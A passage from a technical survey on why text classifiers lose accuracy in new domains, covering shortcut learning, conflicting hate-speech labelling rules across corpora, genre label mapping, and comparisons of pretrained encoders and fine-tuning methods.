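Harkare and colleagues also argue that RoBERTa exploits shortcuts more than BERT because its gap is larger. The reported gaps on hotel reviews are practically equal, at 0.059 for BERT and 0.060 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's gap is larger on tweets (0.271 against 0.240) but smaller on film and product reviews.

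Another approach is to model how the texts of each class are written. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a language model learns to predict each text token by token, starting from a special token for its class. To classify a new text, the model calculates the text's probability under each class and picks the class with the highest probability. The model has to account for the whole text, so one highly predictive word may dominate less. Generative classifiers scored best under shift on all five benchmarks in the study, but only one benchmark consisted of text. The other four consisted of images, and the study used a different kind of generative model for them. Unlike IRM, the approach needs neither several sources nor knowledge of the shortcut, but the language model has to process each text once per class.

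### What attribution scores can and cannot show

An attribution score describes how one model's output depends on one part of a text. If "@united" has a high score in a tweet, the classifier is probably using it, or something correlated with it. The score alone doesn't show whether the token is a shortcut, because that depends on how the token relates to the label in other domains.

Attribution works best when the shortcut is a few distinctive words. It is less suited to text length, or to a house style spread over thousands of words, as in ISOT. In attribution-guided masking, a score assigned to one word may reflect its neighbours, because the scores refer to vectors from the last layer, which already combine information from the whole text.

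Harkare and colleagues tried to predict which transfers fail by measuring how much average attributions differed between the source and target texts. Over 12 pairs of domains, three versions of this measure correlated only weakly with the gap in F1 (0.21, 0.007 and 0.04). One version used only words that occur in both domains, which excluded the domain-specific words most likely to be shortcuts.

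Attribution is more informative when an experimenter also controls the training data, because the cause of a change in attribution is then known. Jung and van der Plas created a shortcut themselves, using two training corpora that were the same size, overlapped as much as possible and differed mainly in how the labels were distributed across languages. They then compared SHAP values, which estimate each token's contribution by masking tokens and observing the change in the output. After training on the imbalanced corpus, tokens that had been nearly irrelevant with the other corpus counted in favour of whichever label was common in their language.

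Researchers can test for a shortcut that nobody planted by editing the text and checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes short code to detect each one in any text. A pattern is kept if statistical tests find that it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the corpus, and if the classifier predicts that label too often when it is wrong. A language model then removes the pattern from a sample of texts while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's probabilities change.

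In a language inference corpus, "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but this does not prove that a classifier uses the word. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns in that corpus and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT relied on, although both models had trained on the same texts. On sentiment, the method found no patterns that the classifiers used, and trying to remove the associated patterns from the model's reasoning did not help.

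Even a confirmed shortcut may explain little of the drop in accuracy between domains. If removing a pattern changes the predicted label in 10% of the texts that contain it, and 5% of target texts contain it, the pattern can account for at most half a point of the drop. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the effect of their patterns more directly by retraining the classifier's last layer on data where each pattern was equally common with every label. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts in language inference. HANS contains far more misleading examples than ordinary text, so the gain on a typical new corpus would probably be smaller.

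## When two corpora label the same text differently

A classifier can learn its source annotators' rule perfectly and still get many target labels wrong because the target annotators followed a different rule. This is called concept shift, and more source data can't fix it. Unlabelled target texts can't reveal it either, because the texts are the same whichever rule the annotators apply. Written guidelines for labelling hate speech differ between corpora, but few researchers have relabelled one corpus under another's guidelines to find out how many labels would change.

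### The ceiling on the cross-domain score

Suppose annotators using the source guidelines label 200 of 1,000 target tweets as toxic, and the target annotators would reverse 150 of the 1,000 labels. A classifier that follows the source guidelines exactly would then be 85% accurate on the target labels. Its macro F1 would depend on which labels were reversed.

Let d be the share of reversed labels, s the share of texts that are toxic under the source rule, and π the share that are toxic under the target rule. Both rules agree that a text is toxic in (s + π − d)/2 of all cases, which gives:

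F1_toxic = 1 − d / (s + π)
F1_normal = 1 − d / (2 − s − π)
macro F1 = 1 − d / [(s + π) · (2 − s − π)]

With d = 0.15 and s = 0.20, the ceilings are:

| Labels the target annotators reverse | Toxic under the target rule | F1 toxic | F1 normal | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from normal to toxic | 35% | 72.7 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| 75 in each direction | 20% | 62.5 | 90.6 | 76.6 |
| 150 from toxic to normal | 5% | 40.0 | 91.4 | 65.7 |

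The score drops most when the target corpus has a narrower rule for what counts as toxic, because three quarters of the tweets the classifier flags are then false alarms. Macro F1 equals the accuracy of 85 only when the shares of texts that are toxic under the two rules, s and π, add up to 1, for example when each rule labels half of the texts toxic.

A classifier trained only on the source corpus can beat these scores only if the labels it gets wrong under the source rule happen to be right under the target rule. If the target rule is broader, lowering the classifier's threshold may have this effect, since borderline texts are the most likely to change label. But nobody would know to lower the threshold without target labels or at least the target guidelines.

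### What four corpora mean by hate speech

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compares the guidelines of four popular Twitter corpora: Waseem, Davidson, Founta and HatEval. The first three appeared in earlier sections, and HatEval comes from a 2019 competition.

| Corpus | Whom hate speech must attack | Further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem | A minority | Using a sexist or racial slur is enough |
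| Davidson | A group or its members | An offensive word alone is not enough |
| Founta | A person or group, because of race, religion, disability, gender or a similar attribute | None, only a short definition |
| HatEval | Women or immigrants | Hatred of anyone else doesn't count, nor does merely offensive language |

A tweet that jokingly calls a friend by a racial slur is hate speech under the Waseem guidelines but probably only offensive under the Davidson ones. An attack on disabled people is hate speech in the Davidson and Founta corpora but not in HatEval. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that these differences in criteria create "essentially different tasks", even when the texts have a lot in common.

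The broader labels are no more consistent. "Offensive" and "abusive" both cover rude language and profanity, but "abusive" usually implies an intention to harm. The Wikipedia label "toxic" depends on a comment's likely effect instead. The first annotators of the Founta corpus used "abusive" and "offensive" so similarly that its creators merged the two labels.

Instructions can change how people label text. In one study described by Yin and Zubiaga, annotators, three quarters of them white, saw the likely dialect of each tweet and were told to consider what it implied about the author. They became significantly less likely to rate tweets in African-American English as offensive. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites similar work on language models, in which changing parts of the definition in a prompt substantially changed the predictions. A user can therefore state the target labeling rule in the prompt.

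Yin and Zubiaga recommend clear definitions that overlap as little as possible, detailed instructions and expert annotators. They also cite a finding that only about two thirds of corpora report how well their annotators agreed. Better agreement within each team would make labels more reliable, but it wouldn't make corpora compatible. Two teams could each agree perfectly while following different rules, and that difference would still limit how well a classifier trained on one corpus could score on the other.

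### What merging labels hides

Researchers need a common set of labels to test a classifier on another corpus. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* that this is possible only if each target label corresponds to one or more source labels. Most studies of abuse detection ensure this by merging all the labels into two classes, as Swamy and colleagues did with their four Twitter corpora.

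Merging the same labels in different ways can create concept shift. HateXplain is a corpus of social media posts that three annotators each labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts both offensive and hateful posts as hate, which makes 59% of the corpus hateful. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) discards posts with an offensive majority and counts the rest as hate only if most annotators chose hate speech. The two studies' HateXplain scores are therefore for different tasks.

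*Self-Train, Then Buy* also applies different labeling rules to its own corpora. If two annotators called a text offensive and one called it hateful, the text counts as hate in the Davidson corpus but is excluded from HateXplain. In the Davidson corpus, 69.8% of the tweets in the hate class had an offensive majority. A classifier trained on one corpus and tested on the other would therefore face a difference in labeling rules that the researchers themselves introduced.

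Merging classes can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the merged class consists mostly of swearing, a classifier can have high recall without recognising hatred of any group.

One alternative is to keep a separate rule for each corpus. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2018 experiment with a neural network, simpler than a transformer, that used the same lower layers for two corpora but separate final layers for each. It clearly outperformed a network trained on the pooled corpora and matched networks trained on a single corpus. This result is consistent with conflicting labels, but separate final layers can also adjust to different class frequencies.

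### Comparing classes through their texts

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the classes of six corpora without relabelling any messages. They represented each message by the average of its word vectors and each class by the average of its message vectors, then calculated the distance between every pair of classes.

Fortuna and colleagues found that classes with the same name were often far apart. Hate speech in the Davidson corpus was close to hate speech in HatEval but further from hate speech in the Waseem corpus. Sexism in the Waseem corpus was closer to general toxicity on Wikipedia than to misogyny in a dedicated misogyny corpus. The umbrella classes "toxicity" and "aggression" weren't close either. They conclude that most public corpora are incompatible because the corpora define equivalent concepts differently.

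The distances alone don't prove this. A class average depends on the topics of the texts as well as on how annotators judged them. Two teams with identical guidelines would produce distant classes if one collected tweets about women and the other collected tweets about immigrants. Fortuna and colleagues took the uniformity of the Waseem racism class as a sign of a clear definition, but the class may also be uniform partly because few people wrote the tweets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in that corpus.

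A classifier can score much lower when only the group under attack changes. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on hate speech against one group and tested it on hate speech against another. F1 for the hateful class often fell from over 70 to under 40. The texts about each group came in equal proportions from the same four corpora, so different labelling rules can't explain much of the fall.

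In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on all six corpora. Perspective had a higher F1 on the Davidson corpus than on Wikipedia comments, even though it was partly trained on Wikipedia. They attribute such differences to diverging definitions, sampling or inconsistent annotation. The share of toxic texts in each corpus could account for much of this difference. Labelling every text toxic gives an F1 of 91 on the Davidson corpus, where 83% of tweets are offensive or hateful, but only 18 on the Wikipedia comments, where 10% are toxic.

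Jin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of definitions from that of texts. Their classifier starts from class names and unlabelled texts. It collects words with similar vectors to each name, uses this word list to label the texts, and trains BERT on the result. They treated the word list as the class definition and replaced it separately from the texts. The task was to identify which group a hateful post attacks, in the Waseem corpus and in SBIC, a corpus of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites:

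| Training texts | Word list from | Waseem to SBIC: accuracy / macro F1 | SBIC to Waseem: accuracy / macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 69.8 / 58.3 | 92.6 / 91.6 |
| Source | Target | 75.1 / 57.8 | 93.4 / 92.9 |
| Target | Target | 81.4 / 76.6 | 96.6 / 96.2 |

The target definition raised accuracy on SBIC by 5.3 points, which Jin and colleagues emphasise as a substantial improvement, but macro F1 hardly changed. Replacing the texts raised macro F1 by 18.8 points, partly because the Waseem corpus contains almost nothing about Asian people, one of the six groups in SBIC. These results suggest that the texts mattered more than the definitions in this experiment. However, a word list is a poor substitute for annotation guidelines, and the task left out the disputed question of whether a post is hateful at all.

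### Mapping genre labels

Genre corpora differ in their labels too. Kuzman, Ljubešić and Pollak, in *Assessing Comparability of Genre Datasets via Cross-Lingual and Cross-Dataset Experiments*, mapped the labels of an English corpus, CORE, and a Slovene one, GINCO, to 12 shared genres. They compared the guidelines, read examples from both corpora, and left out labels that were too broad or too rare to match. They then fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on each corpus. The macro F1 scores were:

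| Trained on | English | Slovene |
|---|---|---|
| English | **71.5** | 57.5 |
| Slovene | 53.9 | **72.5** |

The target drop is 15.0 points when classifiers are trained on English and tested on Slovene, and 17.6 points in the other direction. Language explains little of this, because the drops were 17.8 and 19.4 points after the Slovene texts were machine-translated into English. Classifiers trained on Slovene also had only 486 training texts, compared with 20,350 for English.

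On English texts, the Slovene model's F1 barely changed for news and opinion but fell sharply for promotion, information, forum posts and instructions. Kuzman and colleagues infer that the corpora are comparable for the first two genres. A general failure to transfer would have affected all genres, so the labels for the others may well differ. But F1 also depends on how common each genre is, and the most common genre in the Slovene corpus makes up 26% of its texts but only 3% of the English ones, so recall for each genre would be better evidence.

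In a later study, Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023), in *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections*, based the mapping on classifiers instead of guidelines. They used CORE, GINCO and a third corpus, FTD. The procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune one classifier on each corpus with its own labels.
2. Run each classifier on the other two corpora and count how often each original label coincides with each predicted one.
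3. Match labels that usually coincide, and discard those whose texts scatter over several predicted labels.

The researchers didn't assume that "Instruction" in one corpus and "How-To" in another meant the same thing. The resulting nine genres cover 22 of GINCO's 24 labels and 8 of FTD's 10, but only 22 of CORE's 47 subcategories. The method can discard too many labels, because predictions also scatter when a classifier fails on unfamiliar topics, even if both teams of annotators would agree.

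XLM-R scored 79 on the merged corpus, compared with 62 to 74 on the source corpora with about ten labels each. Kuzman and colleagues attribute the higher score to the variety of the merged data, but removing the labels that were hard to match probably also made the task easier. The score fell to 69 on a new English corpus that two experts labelled with the same nine genres. Sharing labels therefore did not remove the drop on text from a new source, though without a model trained on the new corpus, it is unclear whether its texts were simply harder.

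### Relabelling the target under the source rule

The most direct way to measure concept shift is to relabel a random sample of target texts under the source guidelines. The classifier's score on the new labels shows how well it applies the source guidelines to target texts. Its score on the original labels also reflects how the target guidelines differ from the source guidelines. Since the texts and predictions are the same in both cases, the difference between the two scores comes from the labels alone.

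Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 92% in-domain, 86% on target texts relabelled by the source corpus's rules, and 75% on the same texts with their original labels. The change in texts then accounts for 6 points of the 17-point drop, and the change in labels for 11. The drop due to labels can be smaller than the share of labels reversed, because some reversals turn the classifier's mistakes into correct answers. If a share d of the labels is reversed and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reversals, an accuracy of a falls by d · (2a − 1), which is 10.8 points for a = 0.86 and d = 0.15. A sample of 500 texts estimates a reversal rate of 15% to within about 3 points.

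In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) had eighteen annotators from organisations concerned with online safety relabel 1,600 tweets from existing English, French and Greek corpora, using the United Nations definition of hate speech. Many French and Greek tweets with positive labels were aggressive or toxic but not hateful under this definition. In the English corpus, many tweets labelled negative clearly demeaned a group. Liartis and colleagues decided they couldn't use the original labels as ground truth.

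The study shows that labels change in both directions, but it is less useful for estimating how often they do. The team chose the tweets for balance and variety, not at random. The second labeling used different annotators as well as a different definition, and some of the original labels may have been mistakes.

Liartis and colleagues also scored the same predictions under two labelling rules for borderline tweets, which isolates the effect of the rule. The predictions came from a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. On English tweets, F1 for hate speech was 87 when every borderline tweet counted as hateful and 62 when none did. The published precision and recall imply that about 2.4 times as many tweets count as hateful under the first rule as under the second.

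Attributing reversals to the guidelines also requires knowing how often annotators disagree under the same guidelines. If two people disagree on 10% of texts under one set of guidelines and on 22% under different sets, only the additional 12 percentage points are evidence of concept shift. Researchers should assign annotators to the guidelines at random, since crowdworkers and experts may judge the same text differently.

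Annotators often disagree considerably even when they follow the same guidelines. Researchers usually report this disagreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives an alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain and 0.75 for a Portuguese corpus that two experts labelled. For genre, alpha was 0.53 for the CORE scheme in one study and 0.71 for GINCO. These figures come from different texts and label sets, so they can't replace a comparison on the same sample.

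SBIC contains 1,816 posts from the Waseem corpus, so two teams have already labelled them. Jin and colleagues removed these posts to keep the corpora separate, but comparing the two sets of labels would be an easy way to test whether the teams labelled the same text differently.

Reading the classifier's most confident errors takes even less work. Jin and colleagues quote a tweet from the Waseem corpus, labelled "sexist", that tells a contestant on a cooking show that the others have fought hard too. A classifier trained on another corpus would probably be confident that this tweet is normal, and most readers would agree. If many confident errors are correct under the source guidelines, the labelling rules differ. However, such disagreements are more common among these errors than in the whole corpus, and a classifier that relies on shortcuts also makes confident errors.

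### Disagreement as information

According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers increasingly regard disagreement between annotators as a signal rather than an error, because people with different backgrounds perceive hate speech differently. In *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts. For 172 posts, every expert who labelled the post considered it hate speech, and for 288, at least one did. The prevalence of hate speech is therefore 38% if the label requires a unanimous vote and 64% if one vote is enough.

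The objection is right about disagreement under a single set of guidelines, and this disagreement affects how to measure concept shift. Suppose that 40% of annotators would call a certain tweet hateful under either of two sets of guidelines. The probability of each label given the text is then the same in both domains, so there is no concept shift. But the majority in a team of three would call the tweet hateful only 35% of the time, and two such teams would give it different labels 46% of the time. Majority voting is the usual method, and 48 corpora in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) use it. Majority labels that differ only by chance can therefore look like concept shift. Comparing the shares of votes avoids this problem if several annotators label each text and the corpus includes their individual votes.

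Some differences between corpora, though, come from their labeling rules rather than from annotators' perception. The HatEval guidelines exclude hatred of disabled people, even when an annotator finds it hateful. If a classifier trained on the Founta corpus flags such a tweet, the prediction counts as an error on HatEval even though it is correct under the Founta rule.

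## What the pretrained model and the fine-tuning method contribute

Two classifiers trained on the same source corpus can score differently on the same target because they use different pretrained models or fine-tuning methods. RoBERTa usually beats BERT in a new domain, but most of its lead already exists in-domain. Chance also affects scores. In one experiment, 100 copies of BERT scored within 1.2 points of each other in-domain, but between 5 and 55 on one part of a new test set.

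### The first comparisons with older models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with older kinds of model. These included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. One experiment used two corpora of film reviews: SST-2, with short extracts from professional critics, and IMDb, with long reviews by ordinary viewers. The accuracies were:

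| Model | SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDb | IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.2 |
| LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 17.9 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.1 |

The pretrained transformers had higher scores and smaller drops than the other models. BERT-large's drop was no smaller than BERT-base's. RoBERTa's drop was smaller than BERT-large's mainly when the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, where RoBERTa lost 1.5 points and BERT-large lost 4.6. In the other direction, RoBERTa lost 4.6 points and BERT-large lost 5.0.

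The choice of transformer hardly mattered when the change of domain was mild. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers on reviews of American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants and tested them on the other cuisines. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points for BERT-base, 0.9 for both BERT-large and RoBERTa, and 2.5 for the bag-of-words model, while DistilBERT gained about half a point. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test reviews per cuisine, so differences of a point could easily be due to chance.

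Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that transformers transfer better partly because their pretraining text is large and varied. They note that this can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe, a set of word vectors that some of the older models used, was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT.

The transformers were also better than the LSTM at using low confidence to detect unfamiliar texts, but RoBERTa was worse at this than BERT. In an SST-2 classifier, a confidence threshold that catches 95% of texts from other datasets would also reject about 92% of genuine film reviews with the LSTM, 33% with BERT-base, 31% with BERT-large and 43% with RoBERTa.

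Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when some of the data was noisy.

### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same shifts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLUE-X*, included all three models in one benchmark. They fine-tuned each model on eight standard tasks, among them sentiment, language inference and recognising paraphrases, and tested it on 15 datasets from other sources. The sentiment classifiers, for example, learned from SST-2 and then labelled reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. The drop in the published table is a percentage of the in-domain score, so this table also gives it in points:

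| Model | In-domain average | Cross-domain average | Drop in points | Drop in percent | Sentiment, cross-domain | Language inference, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| XLNet-base | 82.3 | 64.6 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.3 | 68.7 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 92.8 | 74.2 |
| BERT-large | 83.3 | 65.8 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 91.5 | 73.3 |
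| XLNet-large | 86.8 | 69.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 93.8 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 93.1 | 77.3 |

The models' cross-domain averages differ by up to 7.5 points, but their drops from in-domain scores differ by less than 2. RoBERTa-large leads BERT-base by 5.7 points in-domain and 7.5 points cross-domain, so only 1.8 points of its cross-domain lead come from a smaller drop. This fits the transfer table for four sentiment corpora, in which BERT and RoBERTa had almost equal average drops.

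RoBERTa-large beat XLNet-large by 1.9 points on the cross-domain average, but 70% of this difference comes from one of the eight tasks. In that task, the models were trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on paraphrases from other sources. RoBERTa-large scored 76.1 and XLNet-large scored 65.3, slightly below XLNet-base. XLNet-large was slightly ahead on sentiment and language inference. These results therefore give no good reason to prefer either model for classifying reviews.

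The averages also combine different metrics. One task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, uses a correlation coefficient, and none of the six models scored above 26 on it in the new domain. The drops on ordinary text classification are much smaller than 16 to 18 points.

GLUE-X contains no models trained on the target datasets, so it gives only source drops. For its human baseline, annotators saw instructions and a few source examples, then labelled 1,000 texts from each target dataset. Their average score fell from 87.1 on the source data to 80.1 on the target data, though the human scores for three of the tasks were still provisional. Part of the models' drop therefore probably comes from target texts that are harder or labelled by a different rule. On sentiment, the annotators scored 92.4, slightly below RoBERTa-large.

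### Architecture, pretraining data and size

Most comparisons between pretrained models change several things at once. These are the gains in the GLUE-X averages when one model replaces another:

| Replacement | What changes | In-domain gain | Cross-domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base by BERT-large | Size | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-base by RoBERTa-large | Size | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| XLNet-base by XLNet-large | Size | 4.5 | 5.1 |
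| BERT-large by RoBERTa-large | Amount and variety of text, length of pretraining, details of the pretraining task | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| BERT-large by XLNet-large | Pretraining task, architecture, amount and variety of text | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Model size is the only factor whose effect has been cleanly separated from the others. Larger models improved slightly more in new domains than in the domain they were trained on, so their drops were about half a point smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such benefit, but an effect this small would have been hard to see in their data. Calderon and colleagues, who compared more models, also found smaller drops in larger ones.

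Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the number of parameters, but "model family" would be a more accurate name for what their study varied. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, beats BERT-large, with 335 million, by 2.9 points across domains. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so this difference must come from pretraining. ELECTRA, a family pretrained to spot replaced words, supports the idea that the pretraining task matters. Its smallest version has 13 million parameters and scored 65.1 across domains, one point more than BERT-base.

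None of these comparisons separates the effect of the amount of pretraining text from the effect of its variety, because RoBERTa's developers increased both. They also don't show whether XLNet's pretraining task helps in new domains, because XLNet also had far more pretraining text than BERT. Testing the task's effect would require pretraining models of the same size on the same text, changing only the task, and fine-tuning each model several times.

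### Harder shifts in BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that tests such as training on SST-2 and evaluating on IMDb are too easy, because both corpora contain film reviews. For each of five tasks, their benchmark, BOSS, pairs one large source corpus with three target corpora. They chose targets that differ from the source in content and cause large drops in performance.

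T5 is a transformer that produces its answers as text. A T5 model trained to label the sentiment of Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative was 90.9% accurate on Amazon, 92.7% on IMDb, 89.3% on Yelp, 75.2% on short reviews of films, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a sentiment classifier. The last three were kept as targets. The model's accuracy on the other corpora therefore ranged from 1.8 points above its Amazon accuracy to 43.6 points below it. The choice of encoder made far less difference in GLUE-X.

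BOSS is thus a collection of deliberately hard cases, and its average drop is weak evidence about a typical change of domain. It also includes no models trained on the targets. Some of the drop on tweets may come from the neutral class, since a three-star review and a tweet that annotators consider neutral may have little in common. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness (2023)* also warns that purpose-built challenge sets may not reflect ordinary changes such as a new genre. It found that once a challenge set stops being difficult, models of various types and sizes all do well on it.

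Yuan and colleagues also varied the model's size, the number of training examples and steps, and the number of weights that fine-tuning could change. On sentiment, the cross-domain score rose linearly with the in-domain score, but more slowly. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a classifier that improves from 80 to 90 in-domain might improve from 45 to 50 across domains. Its drop would grow from 35 to 40, so ranking classifiers by their drop would favour the one that scores lower in both settings.

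In GLUE-X, by contrast, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised the cross-domain average by about 1.3 points for every point gained in-domain. Better pretraining may therefore help with transfer in a way that more fine-tuning does not, although the two benchmarks also contain different tasks.

Special fine-tuning methods made little difference in BOSS. FreeLB was the most successful of five methods. It slightly alters the token vectors during training to make the classifier less sensitive to small changes. It raised accuracy on short film reviews by 1.5 points and lowered it on tweets by 2.0. It also gained 6.1 points on AdvCivil, a set of altered website comments, but this gain is uncertain because the study reports two scores for ordinary fine-tuning on AdvCivil that are 6.8 points apart.

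### Prompted language models and newer encoders

Yuan and colleagues compared the fine-tuned T5 with GPT-3.5, which saw a few source examples in its prompt. The target scores are averages over three datasets:

| Task | T5: source | T5: targets | GPT-3.5: source | GPT-3.5: targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| Language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |

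They conclude that fine-tuned models do better on the source domain and prompted language models do better on new domains. This is convincing for sentiment, though they acknowledge that GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included the public test sets.

The toxicity scores are hard to interpret because class frequencies seem to dominate them. Among the other models in the study, LLaMA had an accuracy of 89.7 on the source comments and 20.2 on AdvCivil, while T0-3B had 10.6 and 80.9. Probably LLaMA labelled almost every comment normal, T0-3B labelled almost every comment toxic, and about 10% of the source comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic. If so, the fine-tuned T5's 88.6 on the source comments is no better than always answering "normal", and GPT-3.5's 80.6 on AdvCivil is no better than always answering "toxic".

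The same change in prevalence could also explain why classifiers with higher accuracy on the source had lower accuracy on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to shortcuts, but a classifier that predicts "normal" more often would also gain accuracy on the source and lose it on AdvCivil. Reporting the recall of each class would show which explanation is right.

ModernBERT, an updated BERT-type encoder released in 2024, has a mixed record against older encoders. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse (2025)* compared it with RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 on telling human writing from AI writing. ModernBERT scored highest on familiar domains (ROC-AUC 0.986) and on four new domains with text from a new language model (0.943).

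Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, found RoBERTa ahead of ModernBERT instead. The task was to sort products from an online shop into 351 categories. They also prompted Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with likely categories and with written rules for telling similar categories apart, which a language model had derived from errors on the training data. The macro F1 scores were:

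| Condition | ModernBERT-base | RoBERTa-base | Qwen3-32B with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training data | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| 20% of training labels replaced | 60.0 | 61.0 | 72.1 |
| 10% of training data | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |
| Altered test texts, average change | −17.0 | −9.0 | −5.0 |

The encoders did better than the prompted model when data was clean and plentiful, and much worse when labels were noisy or each category had about three examples. Gupta and colleagues did not test a change of domain. Their results on altered test texts suggest that the prompted model's scores would fall less in a new domain, but altering a text is different from changing the platform or topic.

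*BTZSC (2026)* compares encoders on eight classification tasks without training examples for those tasks. Many of the models had been trained on language inference, so they could classify a text by judging whether it implies a statement about the label. Their average accuracy was 42 for BERT-base, 43 for RoBERTa-base, 50 for DeBERTa-v3-base and 51 for ModernBERT-base. Another version of ModernBERT-base, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, scored 68. The type of training after pretraining therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between BERT and ModernBERT.

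### How fine-tuning can distort an encoder

Fine-tuning begins with a pretrained encoder and a classification layer whose weights are random. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that training both together can make the encoder worse on inputs unlike the source data. They prove this for a simple linear model that predicts a number.

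Suppose that two numbers describe each text. The number x₁ measures features that occur in both domains, and x₂ measures features that occur only in the target. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the classification layer multiplies it by a weight v. Pretraining has produced a perfect encoder with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 1 would give the correct output for every text. The layer starts at v = 0. Fine-tuning on source texts with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 then goes as follows:

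1. The output is v · b₁ and should be 1, so the loss is (v · b₁ − 1)².
2. The gradient is 2(v · b₁ − 1) · b₁ for v and 2(v · b₁ − 1) · v for b₁. Both weights rise.
3. The gradient for b₂ contains x₂ as a factor. Since x₂ is 0 in every source text, b₂ stays at 1.
4. Training ends when v · b₁ = 1. Because b₁ has risen to 1.27, v only needs to reach 0.79.
5. For a target text with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is v · b₂ = 0.79 instead of 1.

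If the training steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays constant, here at −1, and the final values follow from this. The classifier fits the source perfectly, but the layer has adapted to a source feature that changed during training and applies the same weight to a target feature that stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

The distortion depends on how far the layer starts from a good solution. If v had started at 2, training would have ended with v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55, and the output for the target text would have been 1.82. The argument doesn't rely on the popular explanation that a random layer damages the encoder by sending large gradients into it at the start. The calculation assumes tiny steps, so a lower learning rate would not prevent the distortion. Stopping early doesn't help either, because fine-tuning in the linear model never passes through a state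 that does as well on the target as training the layer alone, provided the pretrained features are good enough.

A transformer uses the same weights for all texts, so fine-tuning also changes its vectors for target texts, but less. In an experiment on animal photos, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's vector moved during fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. The vectors for target images moved less, as predicted, but the difference was small.

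### Training the classification layer first

The remedy is to freeze the encoder and train only the classification layer, then fine-tune the whole model from there. In the example, the first stage brings v to 1 while b₁ and b₂ stay at 1. The loss is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing, and the output for the target text is correct.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on images, with ten changes of domain such as from drawings to photos:

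| Method | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training the layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Layer first, then the whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 |

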